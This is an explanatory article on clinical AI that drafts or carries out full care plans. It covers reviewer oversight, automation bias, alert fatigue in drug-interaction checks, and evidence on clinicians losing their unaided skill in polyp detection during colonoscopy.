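# Clinical AI that proposes complete care plans: oversight, clinicians' skills and liability

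## How a complete plan differs from a warning

Clinical decision support is software that gives a clinician information or advice about a particular patient. Hospitals have used it for decades, mostly for narrow jobs such as warning that two drugs interact or marking a possible tumour on an image. Newer software uses language models, which are AI systems trained on text and able to write free-form clinical advice. Some of it now drafts a patient's whole care plan, which covers the working diagnosis, tests, treatment, follow-up and referral. A few systems prescribe within narrow limits. As software makes more of these decisions, it becomes less clear which errors a human reviewer can still catch, whether clinicians keep their own skills, and who is responsible for harm.

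### One patient, four outputs

A hypothetical 79-year-old man comes to hospital with pneumonia. He has chronic kidney disease, so his body clears many drugs slowly, and he takes warfarin, a blood thinner, for an irregular heartbeat. Software could help his doctor at four levels.

| Level | What the software produces | What the doctor does |
|---|---|---|
| Alert | She orders the antibiotic levofloxacin at full dose, and a warning appears that the dose is too high for his kidneys | Changes the dose, or overrides the warning |
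| Options | A ranked list of antibiotic regimens for pneumonia in a patient with weak kidneys | Picks one, or none |
| Drafted plan | Diagnosis, chest X-ray, blood cultures, levofloxacin at a reduced dose, fluids, his usual medicines, repeat kidney tests, a ward bed, a follow-up visit | Edits the draft and approves it |
| Executed plan | The same plan, with the orders already on their way to pharmacy, laboratory and ward | Watches, and steps in if something looks wrong |

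Scope is how much of a clinical decision the AI's output covers. A drafted plan has a wider scope than an alert. If the AI also carries out the plan, this adds no clinical content, but it removes the pause in which the doctor could object.

Scope discipline means keeping a system's output within the task that people asked it to do, tested it on and authorised it for. This is a working label, not an established legal or clinical term. Two related terms are established. "Scope of practice" is what a licence allows a professional to do, and "intended use" is the purpose for which a manufacturer offers a device. If the hospital tested its software only on choosing antibiotics, and the software also proposes a new warfarin dose for this patient, that is a lapse of scope discipline even if the dose is right.

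Oversight means that a human checks the output and can change or stop it. If the AI only drafts a plan, the doctor can check every case before anything happens, but if the AI also carries out the plan, she is more likely to audit a sample or respond when something goes wrong. Wu, Nateghi Haredasht and colleagues (2025), in *First, do NOHARM*, expect health systems to move towards auditing because clinicians cannot keep reviewing every output as the volume grows.

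### Two ways to trust a machine too much

Automation bias is over-reliance on a machine's suggestions. A clinician makes an error of commission by following wrong advice, and an error of omission by missing something the machine did not flag. *Deciding with the machine*, an article on nursing judgment, describes an error of omission on a ward, where a novice delays reporting a patient's slow decline because the system has flagged nothing. Alert fatigue is the decline in response after too many unhelpful alerts. In the article's example, a nurse dismisses the night's third sepsis warning by reflex after weeks of false alarms.

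Experiments in breast screening have roughly measured both errors. Sánchez (2026), in *Augmentation or erosion?*, reviews one in which 27 radiologists read mammograms alongside suggestions that they believed came from an AI. When the suggestion was wrong, the share of mammograms rated correctly fell from 82.3% to 45.5% among very experienced readers and from 79.7% to 19.8% among inexperienced ones. A separate eye-tracking study of ten readers from Britain's National Health Service examined omission. Of the cancers that the AI had missed, readers found a median of 71% unaided and 39% with the AI. Both studies were small and used far more machine errors than would occur in a screening service, so they are better evidence that the effect exists than of its size in practice.

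Deskilling is a clinician's loss of a skill through relying on a tool. In an American Medical Association (AMA) survey summarised in O'Reilly's *More than 80% of physicians use AI professionally* (2026), 88% of doctors had at least some concern about it. Sánchez's search found only one study that measured it directly, in colonoscopy. With care plans, the skill at risk would be composing a plan, and a reviewer needs much the same skill to notice that someone else's plan is wrong.

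### What the reviewer has to check

The doctor sees the alert about levofloxacin after she has ordered the drug. She knows why she chose it, and the alert gives her one fact to weigh against that choice. Clinicians override most drug interaction alerts, often with good reason, but with each one they at least have a small question to answer. By contrast, she may see a drafted plan before she has formed any view of the patient. She has to judge each line, how the lines affect one another, and what is missing.

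The hypothetical plan shows why the last two are hard. It is reasonable to reduce the levofloxacin dose because of this man's kidneys and to continue warfarin for his heart. But levofloxacin can strengthen the effect of warfarin, so a patient taking both needs an early blood test of clotting. If the plan leaves that test out, the patient may bleed even though each item in the plan is reasonable on its own.

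Sánchez proposes a general account of the difference. A clinician can check a flag cheaply, by looking at the flagged spot, whereas checking a conclusion takes much the same reasoning as reaching it. Sánchez calls this a hypothesis, since no trial has tested it. It fits a pattern that *Cognitive reshaping and resurgence of humanness*, a review on medical education, describes: the harder an output is to verify, the more readily people defer to it. (American law also cares about this. Whether a clinician can independently review the basis for a recommendation is one test of whether the software counts as a medical device.)

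A more detailed plan takes more work to check. In *Agentic AI Comes to Medicine*, the cardiologist Eric Topol gives an example from a study of Google's system AMIE. A physician wrote only to give an antibiotic, while AMIE specified amoxicillin, 500 mg, three tablets a day for seven days, with a check for penicillin allergy. AMIE's version is more useful to a pharmacist, but the drug, dose, frequency and duration could each be wrong.

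The best evidence on what plans leave out comes from Wu and colleagues. They built 100 cases from real written questions that primary care doctors had sent to specialists at Stanford, and listed 4,249 actions a doctor might plausibly take, or about 42 per case. Three physicians rated each action from 1 to 9. If a system failed to recommend an action rated 7 or above, that was an error of omission; recommending one rated 3 or below was an error of commission. (Here the words describe faults in the plan, where automation bias concerns faults in the person reading it. An omission in the plan turns into harm when the reader makes an omission too.)

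Twenty language models and four clinical tools that search medical references before answering made potentially severe errors in 2.9% to 24.6% of cases, depending on the system. Omissions made up more than 80% of these errors. Wu and colleagues point out that an incomplete answer looks just like a complete one.

Strict marking explains some of this. The automatic grader often counted an action as omitted if the answer implied it without stating it, and many of the omissions were for counselling and follow-up, which a doctor might arrange anyway. The figures best describe what would happen if a doctor treated the answer as the whole plan. Doing nothing could have caused severe harm in 37% of the cases, a higher rate than for any system tested, so a plan with gaps can still be much better than no plan.

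Oversight can fail when reviewers leave out good advice, as well as when they approve too much. In a randomised part of the same study, 101 American physicians wrote management plans with and without AI help. Those with access to AI did better, but they often left out the AI's sound recommendations and still scored below many of the AI systems working alone. If they had added everything the assistant suggested, the combined plans would have scored higher than both the plans they actually wrote and the assistant's own.

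Human review can remove many errors from drafts. *For the record*, a review of software that turns clinical conversations into notes, reports that human review cut clinically significant errors in speech-recognition notes from 63.6% to 7.8%. But a clinician who reviews a note was in the room and can compare it with what she remembers people saying. She has no such memory to compare with a plan that software composed. Even with notes, the paper found that omissions were harder to spot than mistakes, because the reader has to notice that something is missing.

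### How small error rates add up

Suppose a plan has twelve items, each with a 98% chance of being right, and errors are independent. The chance that all twelve are right is $0.98^{12}$, or about 78%. More than one plan in five would therefore contain an error for the reviewer to catch, even though each item is very reliable on its own.

If a reviewer corrects a share $c$ of the wrong items and never makes a correct item wrong, the chance that the whole plan is correct is $(1 - e(1 - c))^n$, where $e$ is the error rate per item before review and $n$ is the number of items.

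| Share of wrong items caught | Errors left per item | Plans with all twelve items right |
|---|---|---|
| None | 2% | about 78% |
| 30% | 1.4% | about 84% |
| 70% | 0.6% | about 93% |
| 96% | 0.08% | about 99% |

The result depends heavily on the assumption that the reviewer never makes a right item wrong. If she catches 70% of errors but also makes one right item in a hundred wrong, the result drops from 93% to about 83%, and most of the benefit of her review is lost.

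The 30% row is close to the result of one study, even if it looks pessimistic. PC Med Project's *Do Physicians Correctly Identify Errors in AI Generated Responses* describes how Biro and colleagues (2025) gave 20 primary care physicians 18 patient messages with AI-drafted replies, four of which contained errors. According to a summary by epocrates, a medical reference service, 13 to 15 of the 20 failed to deal with the errors adequately, which implies a catch rate of roughly 25% to 35%. The study was a small simulation about messages. Reviewers might take more care over a treatment plan, but a plan is also harder to check.

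Treating errors as independent is a simplification, because real errors cluster. If the man actually has heart failure and not pneumonia, the antibiotic and much of the follow-up are wrong too. An out-of-date kidney result would affect every dose that depends on it. For the same average error rate, clustering leaves more plans entirely right but makes the bad ones much worse. In the extreme case, where the twelve items are either all right or all wrong, 98% of plans are entirely right and 2% are entirely wrong.

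The calculation also scores levofloxacin and warfarin as two correct items, because it does not account for harmful combinations. It does not count the missing clotting test either, which was not one of the twelve items.

The reviewer's misses also cluster. A doctor who has accepted the wrong diagnosis will probably accept the treatment that follows from it, so she may catch 70% of isolated errors but far fewer when the whole plan rests on a mistake. It helps if the reviewer makes different errors from the plan's author. Wu and colleagues saw signs of this when they had AI models review each other's plans. Teams that mixed models from different companies did better than teams in which one company's models reviewed their own work. However, adding a reviewer did not always help, and the gains depended on having a strong model check last.

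### What clinicians use in late 2026

Many American doctors use AI, but it is unclear how many use it to draft care plans. O'Reilly reports that in the AMA survey of nearly 1,700 doctors, 81% used AI at work and 17% used it to assist with diagnosis. The closest category to drafting plans was "discharge instructions, care plans or progress notes", at 30%, so at most 30% used AI for care plans specifically, and the share could be much lower.

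The products differ in where the plan's content comes from, which affects the reviewer more than the length of the output does. Several write down what the clinician has already decided. In February 2026, Epic released a feature that listens to the visit, drafts the note and queues orders. Epic has 43.7% of the American market for acute-care hospital records, according to Fierce Healthcare's *Epic expands AI ambitions with agent platform, Cosmos-powered predictions and workflow automation* (2026). In one of Epic's own examples, a physician assistant saw a patient recovering from open-heart surgery, and the software drafted orders for the ointments and medicines they had discussed, so she could check the orders against her own memory.

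Oracle (2026) offers something similar for laboratory tests, imaging, prescriptions and follow-up appointments. Its software also fills in order details using the patient's order history and the usual preferences of the physician and the organisation. The orders may therefore include details that nobody mentioned during the visit, and those need a closer look.

Other products propose the content themselves. Epic's Best Care Choices works at the options level. It shows how similar patients responded to different treatments, and Fierce Healthcare reports that nearly 60 organisations have it running. Glass Health's software goes further and uses the visit and the patient's chart to draft a list of possible diagnoses and then an assessment and plan, according to the company's own *AI for Doctors 2026*. Mayo Clinic's technology arm launched a chatbot in November 2026 that helps with diagnosis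 and care decisions in more than 35 specialties, according to *Mayo Clinic Platform launches AI tool to streamline clinical decision-making* (Vaidya and Hughes, 2026). It competes with general assistants that doctors already consult, including OpenAI's ChatGPT for Clinicians and UpToDate Expert AI, a version of a long-established medical reference. A chatbot's scope depends largely on the question, because a doctor can ask about one dose or paste in the case and ask what to do.

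Software that carries out tasks is also reaching the market. Heidi, a company that began with AI note-taking, launched Heidi II in October 2026. *Heidi II Launches Autonomous Clinical Agents to Execute 10M Weekly Visit Tasks* (Pennic, 2026) describes it as a move from documenting visits to carrying out the tasks that arise in them.

Vendors of drafting and advice tools still rely on the clinician as the final check. Healthcare Dive reported that Epic requires clinicians to review draft notes and suggested orders before anyone places the orders. In *ChatGPT for Clinicians*, OpenAI tells users that they remain responsible for all care decisions and should verify information independently as appropriate.

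## Drug interaction alerts and why clinicians override them

For decades, doctors have had the final say on drug interaction alerts, and researchers have counted their responses. Clinicians dismiss about four in five alerts, even though each one warns of only one hazard.

### From order to override

The hypothetical man with pneumonia already takes warfarin. When his doctor selects levofloxacin in the electronic ordering system, the software checks it against his medication list, finds the pair in a database of known interactions, and interrupts her with a message. According to *Factors Influencing Health Care Professionals' Perceptions of Frequent Drug–Drug Interaction Alerts*, these messages describe the interaction and its possible harms, and often recommend monitoring, a different dose or stopping one of the drugs.

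ONC, the American federal office for health information technology, requires the systems it certifies to show the warning before the clinician completes the order, under its *§170.315(a)(4) Drug-drug, drug-allergy interaction checks for CPOE* (CPOE is computerised order entry). The software only has to check structured data, meaning coded entries in the record, so if the man's warfarin appears only in a scanned letter from another hospital, the alert may never appear. Authorised staff can also choose how severe an interaction must be to trigger a warning, so two hospitals with the same software can show their doctors very different numbers of alerts. The office has since proposed dropping many certification requirements. According to ASTP/ONC's *HTI-5 Proposed Rule Chart*, the proposal would keep the interaction check but drop a linked requirement on safe and usable design.

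What a prescriber has to do after an alert appears depends on the alert's design. Hussain, Reynolds and Zheng (2019), in *Medication safety alert fatigue may be reduced via interaction design*, reviewed 39 articles and found that 83% of the alert systems in them interrupted prescribers with pop-ups. Prescribers can typically cancel the order or continue with it. Some pop-ups offer a shortcut, such as a button that lowers the dose, and some require the prescriber to pick or type a reason before continuing. A "hard stop" makes it very slow or impossible to proceed. Hussain and colleagues note that hard stops have sometimes kept patients from getting potentially life-saving treatment in time.

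For this patient, a sensible response might be to keep both drugs and order an early clotting test. A pop-up that offers only "cancel" and "continue" would record that as an override.

### What an override rate can show

In *Exploring Alert Fatigue, Mitigation Strategies, and Enhancing Drug-Drug Interaction Alert Acceptance*, O'Sullivan, Starkey and Pirmohamed (2025) reviewed 44 studies and estimated that clinicians override an average of 79.8% of interaction alerts (95% confidence interval 73.0% to 86.7%). Rates in individual studies ranged from 55.4% to 95.7%.

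The review also found that the rate of inappropriate overrides ranged from 3.2% to over 90%. Differences between doctors alone are unlikely to explain such a wide range. It probably also reflects which alerts the researchers examined and how strictly they judged the overrides.

Many alerts are right about the drugs but irrelevant to the patient, for instance because he has taken both for years without trouble, so a high override rate does not by itself show that patients were harmed. *Drug–drug interactions in critically ill patients* reports that clinicians in intensive care override about 90% of interaction alerts, and that about 84% of those overrides appear appropriate. That leaves roughly 14 doubtful overrides per 100 alerts, which is still a problem but a much smaller one than the 90% rate suggests.

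An override can follow the alert's advice. *An Evaluation of Drug-Drug Interaction Alerts Produced by Clinical Decision Support Systems* (Alanazi, Alalawi and Aldosari, 2023) studied 7,098 alerts at a hospital in Medina, Saudi Arabia, where physicians overrode 92.2% of them. The most common reasons were "Will Monitor as Recommended" (33%) and "Will Adjust the Dose as Recommended" (27.1%). If the physicians did what they wrote, most of these overrides were in effect acceptances. But they may not have done so. Hussain and colleagues cite a study that found evidence of monitoring in only 36% of the cases where the prescriber had promised it.

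Counting clicks also misses later changes, because a doctor may dismiss the alert and lower the dose ten minutes afterwards. Hussain and colleagues found three studies that both counted clicks and searched patients' charts for later changes. The chart searches gave acceptance rates about twice as high, for example 47% against 18% in one study. However, chart searches can overstate acceptance because they include changes the doctor might have made without the alert.

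Data on clinical outcomes would be more useful than either measure, but only five of the 44 studies in O'Sullivan and colleagues' review assessed them.

### Why most alerts are false alarms

Even fairly accurate software produces mostly false alarms when real hazards are rare. As an illustration, suppose doctors place 1,000 drug orders, of which 10 would put the patient at risk from an interaction. The software has 90% sensitivity, so it flags 9 of the 10. It has 85% specificity, so it also wrongly flags 15% of the 990 safe orders, or about 149. The doctors therefore see about 158 alerts, of which roughly one in 18 is real.

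A doctor with perfect judgment would override 149 of those 158 alerts, or 94%, well above the pooled rate of 79.8% in the real studies. At the pooled rate, doctors would override about 126 alerts and accept about 32. The override rate would be the same whether those 126 included all nine real hazards or none.

In general, if a share $p$ of orders is hazardous, and the software has sensitivity $s$ and specificity $q$, the share of alerts that are real is:

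$$\frac{sp}{sp + (1-q)(1-p)}$$

This share is the positive predictive value. The table shows how it changes while sensitivity stays at 90%.

| Hazards per 1,000 orders | Specificity | True alerts | False alerts | Share of alerts that are real |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 10 | 85% | 9 | about 149 | 6% |
| 10 | 95% | 9 | about 50 | 15% |
| 10 | 99% | 9 | about 10 | 48% |
| 50 | 85% | 45 | about 143 | 24% |

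Better sensitivity would barely help. Even if the software caught all ten hazards in the first row, only about 6% of its alerts would be real. Reducing false alarms, or running the check only where hazards are common, helps much more.

Some real systems do better than the first row. *A Hybrid Rule-Based and Machine Learning–Based Clinical Decision Support System* reports positive predictive values between 13.6% and 57.1% for software that screens prescriptions. Even at 57.1%, more than four alerts in ten were false.

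### Overload or desensitisation

Doctors are right to override many alerts because they are false alarms, but alert fatigue may also make them miss the ones that matter. Ancker, Edwards and colleagues (2017) tested two explanations for alert fatigue in *Effects of workload, work complexity, and repeated alerts on alert fatigue*. One is overload, in which clinicians receive more information than they have time or attention to sort. The other is desensitisation, in which they respond less and less to an alert as they grow used to it. Hospitals should cut uninformative alerts if overload is the cause, but they might do better to retire old alerts or change how they look if the cause is desensitisation.

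Ancker and colleagues analysed records from 112 primary care clinicians at a network of health centres in and around New York City, from January 2010 to June 2013. The records covered about 326,000 drug alerts and 1.27 million reminders about care such as vaccines and cancer screening. They tested for overload by checking whether acceptance was lower among clinicians who had more patients, sicker patients, more alerts per visit or more repeats of the same alert for the same patient. They tested for desensitisation by following new reminders from their launch to see whether acceptance started high and then fell.

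Clinicians were 30% less likely to accept any given reminder for each additional reminder per visit, and 10% less likely for each five-percentage-point rise in the share of reminders that were repeats. (These are relative changes, so a 30% drop would take an acceptance rate of 20% down to 14%.) The number of patients or visits made no clear difference. Only six new reminders had enough data to test for desensitisation, and acceptance peaked early and then fell for only one of them, a flu vaccination reminder. Patients who came late in the season had probably had the vaccine elsewhere.

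These results favour overload, but less strongly than they appear to. The study was observational, and its clearest findings concern reminders. Clinicians accepted fewer than 1% of the drug alerts, so that rate could hardly fall further. They also typically received over 4,000 reminders a year, so they may have stopped paying attention to reminders in general before any of the six new ones arrived. In an earlier trial that Ancker and colleagues cite, responses to alerts about recruiting patients for research fell from about 50% to about 35% over 36 weeks, which looks like desensitisation.

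Another study they cite is more relevant to the man with pneumonia. Expert reviewers examined the charts of patients whose doctors had overridden warfarin interaction alerts. The only factor associated with inappropriate overrides was the number of less important alerts that had appeared at the same time.

The question is hard to settle because researchers rarely define alert fatigue in a way that they can measure. Ray, Wilson and colleagues (2026), in *Alert fatigue measurement in clinical decision support*, examined 22 systematic reviews and found only one with an operational definition, meaning a rule for deciding whether fatigue is present. That review used the number of alerts as a proxy, which measures the suspected cause rather than the effect. Ray and colleagues propose looking for a sustained fall in appropriate responses from an earlier baseline, after allowing for other influences.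 Nobody has validated this measure yet. Under this definition, a steady override rate of 80% is weak evidence of fatigue, because clinicians may have overridden 80% of alerts from the first day.

Interviews suggest that both mechanisms, overload and desensitisation, may operate. Newton, Bamgboje-Ayodele and colleagues (2026) interviewed 20 junior doctors in Australia for *Experiences of Alert Fatigue and Its Contributing Factors in Hospitals*. The doctors did not notice some alerts, and they recognised others by the layout or title and dismissed them without reading. The alerts they consistently found tiring were those that took real effort to understand. Some doctors eventually coped with the effort by dismissing these alerts quickly, which fits overload. One doctor described becoming more careful after a mistake and then growing complacent again, which sounds more like desensitisation.

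Twenty volunteers cannot show how common any of this is, but their accounts help explain why quick dismissals are hard to interpret. A doctor may close an alert in a second because she already knows about the problem and has taken it into account.

### What helps

The best evidence is for showing fewer and more relevant alerts. In a randomised trial of 9,887 patients in nine Dutch intensive care units, the software alerted doctors only to interactions that posed a high risk in intensive care. *Drug–drug interactions in critically ill patients* reports that patients received 12% to 14% fewer high-risk drug combinations, and that staff monitored more of the remaining ones appropriately. This is stronger evidence than a fall in the override rate, because it concerns the drugs that patients received.

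Repeat alerts are another obvious target. In Ancker and colleagues' data, nearly a third of a typical clinician's drug alerts were repeats for the same patient within a year. Clinicians who had overridden the first alert overrode the repeats 99.9% of the time.

Hospitals can also send alerts to someone other than the prescriber, which researchers call role tailoring. Hussain and colleagues compared 22 studies that searched charts for changes. Prescribers accepted 38.67% of the advice from pop-ups and 61.57% of the advice that came in other ways. In four of the seven alternatives to pop-ups, pharmacists received the alerts and could decide which were worth raising with the prescriber. *A Hybrid Rule-Based and Machine Learning–Based Clinical Decision Support System* cites one case in which this kind of filtering raised the positive predictive value from 20.1% to 71%. The studies covered different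 hospitals and kinds of alert, so role tailoring may not explain the whole gap. Role tailoring requires pharmacists who have time to read the false alarms.

A third approach is passive display, which puts information where clinicians are already working without interrupting them. The University of Rochester Medical Center tried this as a replacement for a pop-up that was not about drugs but prompted staff to order infection precautions for patients with possible COVID. The hospital first raised the pop-up's threshold from one symptom to two. Alerts fell, but so did the share of symptomatic inpatients with the right precautions, from 23% to 14%. It then replaced the pop-up in its acute care areas with a panel inside the COVID test order. By the end, alerts had dropped from 8,206 a week to 1,449, and the share with the right precautions had risen to 61%, according to *Addressing Alert Fatigue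 by Replacing a Burdensome Interruptive Alert*.

The project had no control group, and the pandemic was changing at the time. Unlike the old pop-up, the new panel also added the precautions to the test order automatically, so a doctor who ignored the panel still ordered them. That may explain more of the improvement than the lack of interruption does.

Gentler alerts can be easier to ignore. *Effectiveness of the Prospective Prescription Review System in Reducing Irrational Prescriptions* describes a hospital system with three levels of alert, which intercepted 96.9% of problem prescriptions at the mandatory level, 54.2% at the warning level and 0.99% at the reminder level. The levels covered different kinds of problem, so the form of the alert cannot account for the whole difference.

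Evidence on sorting alerts by severity is mixed. *Pharmacists’ Perceptions on Safety Alerts of the Drug Utilization Review (DUR)* describes an older comparison in which clinicians accepted 100% of the most severe interaction alerts when the software sorted alerts by severity, and 34% when it did not. Clinicians may have accepted every one because the software gave them no way to refuse. Hussain and colleagues did not find that sorting clearly raised acceptance.

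### One plan in place of many alerts

A drafted care plan could in principle make most alerts unnecessary. Software that reads the whole chart might find the warfarin in the scanned letter, then choose a different antibiotic or keep levofloxacin and add the clotting test. The doctor would read one document and see no pop-ups. Direct comparisons of drafted plans and alerts are hard to find, so most of the relevant evidence comes from older software that bundled drug advice and from AI-drafted messages and notes.

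Bundling recommendations did not help much in older software. In Swiss general practices, a tool called STRIPA reviewed older patients' medicines and gave the doctor a single set of recommendations. It made an average of 3.7 recommendations per patient, and doctors reported acting on about one, according to *A mixed methods analysis of the medication review intervention*. This rate of about 27% is not far above the acceptance rate for interaction alerts, although patients could also decline the changes. Doctors spent an average of 13 minutes per patient preparing the software and 10 minutes on the review. The trial of this approach had a null result, as did several earlier trials of similar software, according to *Optimising prescribing in older adults with multimorbidity and polypharmacy in primary care*.

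*The effect of SENATOR* describes similar trouble among hospital doctors with SENATOR, which combined five kinds of advice in one report, including advice on major drug interactions. *Hospital physicians’ and older patients’ agreement with individualised STOPP/START-based medication optimisation recommendations* later summarised doctors' reasons for not acting on the advice, which included low clinical relevance, lack of time, and a wish to leave long-term medicines to the patient's GP. The first two are also common complaints about pop-ups.

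AI-drafted text seems to give clinicians more to read. *A systematic review of early evidence on generative AI for drafting responses* describes a study of 10,679 replies to patient messages, in which physicians with access to AI drafts spent more time reading, spent no less time replying and wrote longer replies. *A scoping review of studies on secure messaging through patient portals* found inconsistent time savings, although many clinicians felt less burdened. For visit notes, *For the record* cites a simulation in which clinicians took an average of 4.5 minutes to edit each draft. One junior doctor in Newton and colleagues' study paid most attention to alerts of about ten words, and a care plan will be far longer.

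We can only infer how this applies to care plans. If each plan contains ten drug orders, the 1,000 orders in the earlier example make up 100 plans. If the planning software is no more accurate than the alert software, it will write about 158 interaction warnings into those plans, or one or two per plan. At most nine plans will contain a real one. The doctor would have good reason to skim the warnings, just as she learned to click through the pop-ups.

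The software could instead act on the interactions itself without showing warnings, but doctors could then no longer dismiss a false alarm with a click. In this example, about 149 orders would include a substitute drug or an extra test that the patient did not need, and the doctor would have to notice each one to reverse it.

More accurate software would reduce both problems. At 99% specificity there would be only about ten false alarms in 1,000 orders, and where they appeared would matter much less. A language model that uses the whole chart might reach that specificity, while a table of drug pairs probably could not. So the main argument for replacing alerts with plans is better relevance, and bundling adds little by itself.

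Clinicians' habits could also cause a different error with care plans, because doctors who stop reading plans will tend to approve them, whereas they tend to reject pop-ups they don't read. Newton and colleagues similarly speculate that doctors might accept AI-based alerts automatically because such alerts are usually right, though as far as the researchers knew, none of their interviewees had used them.

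Doctors may still get interaction alerts when AI drafts the plan. Certified American software checks for interactions at order entry, so a doctor who approves a plan with several new drugs could set off several alerts at once. In Ancker and colleagues' data, clinicians who received more reminders per visit accepted fewer of them. A hospital could route these alerts to a pharmacist, or have the software resolve them before the doctor sees the plan. Switching them off would remove a check that uses a fixed list of known interactions and does not depend on the language model identifying them.

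## Polyp-detection AI and the loss of unaided skill

Clinicians dismiss most drug interaction alerts, so they have little chance to become dependent on them. Polyp-detection software is about as narrow, since it only marks spots on a video, but doctors can have it in front of them throughout an examination. Nearly all the direct evidence on whether clinicians lose skill by using AI comes from studies of this software.

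### What the software does

In a colonoscopy, a doctor passes a flexible camera to the far end of the large bowel and inspects the lining while drawing the camera back. She looks mainly for adenomas, polyps that can turn into cancer, and removes those she finds. Computer-aided detection software analyses the video as she works and draws a box around anything that looks like a polyp, sometimes also playing a sound. She decides whether the marked spot is a polyp and what to do about it. The software does not steer the camera, so it cannot mark a polyp behind a fold that she never brings into view.

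The usual measure of an endoscopist's performance is the adenoma detection rate, the share of colonoscopies in which she finds at least one adenoma. Patients of doctors with higher rates are less likely to develop bowel cancer later. However, the rate doesn't distinguish tiny adenomas from large ones, and it depends heavily on who the patients are, because adenomas are much more common in older people.

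In a pooled analysis of 44 randomised trials, cited by Zhou (2025) in *Artificial Intelligence in Colonoscopy*, doctors found adenomas in 44.7% of patients with polyp-detection AI and 36.7% without it. Many of the extra adenomas are very small, and no randomised trial has yet shown that the software reduces cancer or deaths, according to the review *Bridging the Precancerous Gap in Colorectal Cancer*.

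### The Polish study

Budzyń, Romańczyk and colleagues (2025), in *Endoscopist deskilling risk after exposure to artificial intelligence in colonoscopy*, studied four Polish centres that introduced polyp-detection AI in late 2021 for a trial called ACCEPT. The AI then switched on automatically on some days and off on others, so the same doctors worked both with and without it. The researchers compared colonoscopies from about three months before the AI was introduced with those done on AI-free days in the three months after. They left out each centre's first 100 colonoscopies after the introduction to give the doctors time to get used to the AI. The 19 doctors had an average of 27.6 years' experience, and each had done more than 2,000 colonoscopies.

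Across 1,443 examinations without AI, the detection rate fell from 28.4% (226 of 795) to 22.4% (145 of 648), a difference of 6.0 percentage points (95% confidence interval 1.6 to 10.5). On days with AI, the rate was 25.3% (186 of 734).

The fall varied a lot between centres. In this table, the figures for the later period are each centre's totals minus its earlier counts.

| Centre | Before AI | After AI, on AI-free days | Change in points |
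|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 29.4% (58 of 197) | 21.0% (33 of 157) | −8.4 |
| 2 | 21.7% (43 of 198) | 20.9% (23 of 110) | −0.8 |
| 3 | 39.7% (79 of 199) | 27.6% (53 of 192) | −12.1 |
| 4 | 22.9% (46 of 201) | 19.0% (36 of 189) | −3.8 |

Centre 3 affects the result most. In the other centres, the rate falls from 24.7% to 20.2%, a difference that chance alone could plausibly produce. Budzyń and colleagues raise the possibility of regression to the mean, in which an unusually high starting figure moves back towards normal by itself.

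The doctors found advanced adenomas at about the same rate per examination before and after the AI was introduced, and they found six cancers before and eight after. The drop in detection was therefore probably in less dangerous adenomas, although the study was too small to rule out a change in how often doctors found advanced adenomas or cancers.

Budzyń and colleagues suggest that doctors who regularly work with AI come to rely on it and become less motivated, focused and responsible when deciding without it. Unlike automation bias, this would affect patients even when there is no machine suggestion to follow. They cite an eye-tracking experiment in which doctors' eyes moved less across the screen when the software was running.

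### Other explanations for the fall

The study didn't compare these centres with any that never introduced AI, so anything else that changed over that winter could have caused the fall. The later patients were slightly younger, which would lower the detection rate, but more of them were men, which would raise it. Adjusting for age and sex made almost no difference to the result. But the researchers could adjust only for what the centres had recorded, and 37% of patients had no recorded reason for their colonoscopy.

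Workload is a more serious problem. Poland suspended its colonoscopy screening programme on 1 January 2022, which allowed the centres to take more patients from their waiting lists. The number of examinations in the study rose from 795 in the first period to 1,382 in the second, including those done with AI. The doctors may have been more rushed, or the waiting-list patients may have had fewer adenomas to find. The researchers had no data on withdrawal time, the time a doctor spends inspecting the bowel while withdrawing the scope, which would have helped show whether the doctors were rushing.

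Zhou, a gastroenterologist at Stanford, also criticises the lack of detail on how patients entered the study. In the table, each centre contributed almost exactly 200 examinations to the first period, which is odd for a study of all eligible patients. If the centres stopped counting at about 200, part of the apparent rise in workload is an artefact.

The AI days give a partial check because they fall in the same busy months. Budzyń and colleagues cite a trial in which this product raised detection by about 20% in relative terms. The same increase from 28.4% would give a rate of about 34% on AI days, but the actual rate was 25.3%. That would fit with the later patients having fewer adenomas, or with doctors having become less careful on all days and the AI making up for only part of it.

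Budzyń and colleagues prefer a version of the second explanation. They suggest that earlier trials may have overstated the benefit of AI because the doctors working without it had already lost some skill. Zhou replies that this is hard to support without checking whether those doctors had used AI before each trial.

The study covered one product and a short period, and its doctors' detection rates were fairly low by American standards, which set a target of 35%. In their reply to published letters, Budzyń, Romańczyk and Mori describe the work as hypothesis-generating and call for trials to test whether the effect is real.

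### Studies that found no decline

The main contrary study comes from Norway, and Mori is also one of its authors. In *Learning and deskilling effects of artificial intelligence in colonoscopy among endoscopists*, Pedersen, Mori and colleagues (2026) followed 13 doctors through 5,013 colonoscopies before AI was introduced, while it was in use, and after it was removed. They counted examinations in which the doctor found a polyp of at least 5 mm.

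| Doctors | Before AI | With AI | After removal |
|---|---|---|---|
| Six experienced | 28.3% | 26.7% | 27.2% |
| Seven inexperienced | 31.9% | 39.5% | 36.3% |

Neither group did significantly worse after the AI was removed. For the experienced doctors, though, the confidence interval includes a moderate loss, from 28% to about 23%. These doctors did no better with the AI than without it, and may not have relied on it much. The measure excludes polyps under 5 mm, where a loss of vigilance might show first.

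Pedersen and colleagues point out that the Polish study tested doctors who were still using AI on other days, whereas the Norwegian study tested doctors who had stopped. Both results could be right if the effect fades once doctors stop using AI.

A Japanese study is closer to the Polish design. Okumura, Kudo and colleagues (2025), in *Long-term impact of computer-aided adenoma detection*, followed doctors at one centre for three years after it installed the software in half of its endoscopy rooms. The analysis covered 4,712 matched patients. In rooms without AI, doctors who already had high detection rates kept improving, and those with low rates stayed about the same. This is evidence against a lasting decline, but gains from ordinary experience over three years could have hidden a modest one. An accompanying editorial, *Long-term learning and not deskilling*, calls the result reassuring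 but notes that the research team included developers of the software.

The detection rate may also fail to reflect the more serious harm of missed cancers and large adenomas. Henry and East (2026) note in a letter about the Japanese data, *Artificial intelligence-supported polyp detection (CADe) at colonoscopy*, that doctors found more of both in the rooms without AI. They suggest that the boxes may draw attention towards trivial polyps. In *Reply to Henry and East*, the researchers answer that the numbers were small (31 cancers without AI and 16 with it) and that the overall rate of advanced growths did not differ significantly. The patients in the two sets of rooms may also have differed, since the study was not randomised.

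### When a loss of unaided skill would matter

Even if unaided skill does decline, patients as a whole can still benefit when the AI is nearly always on. Suppose it adds $g$ percentage points to the detection rate when it is on, and unaided detection drops by $d$ points when it is off, both compared with the time before AI. Overall detection improves if the share of examinations with AI is greater than

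$$\frac{d}{g + d}$$

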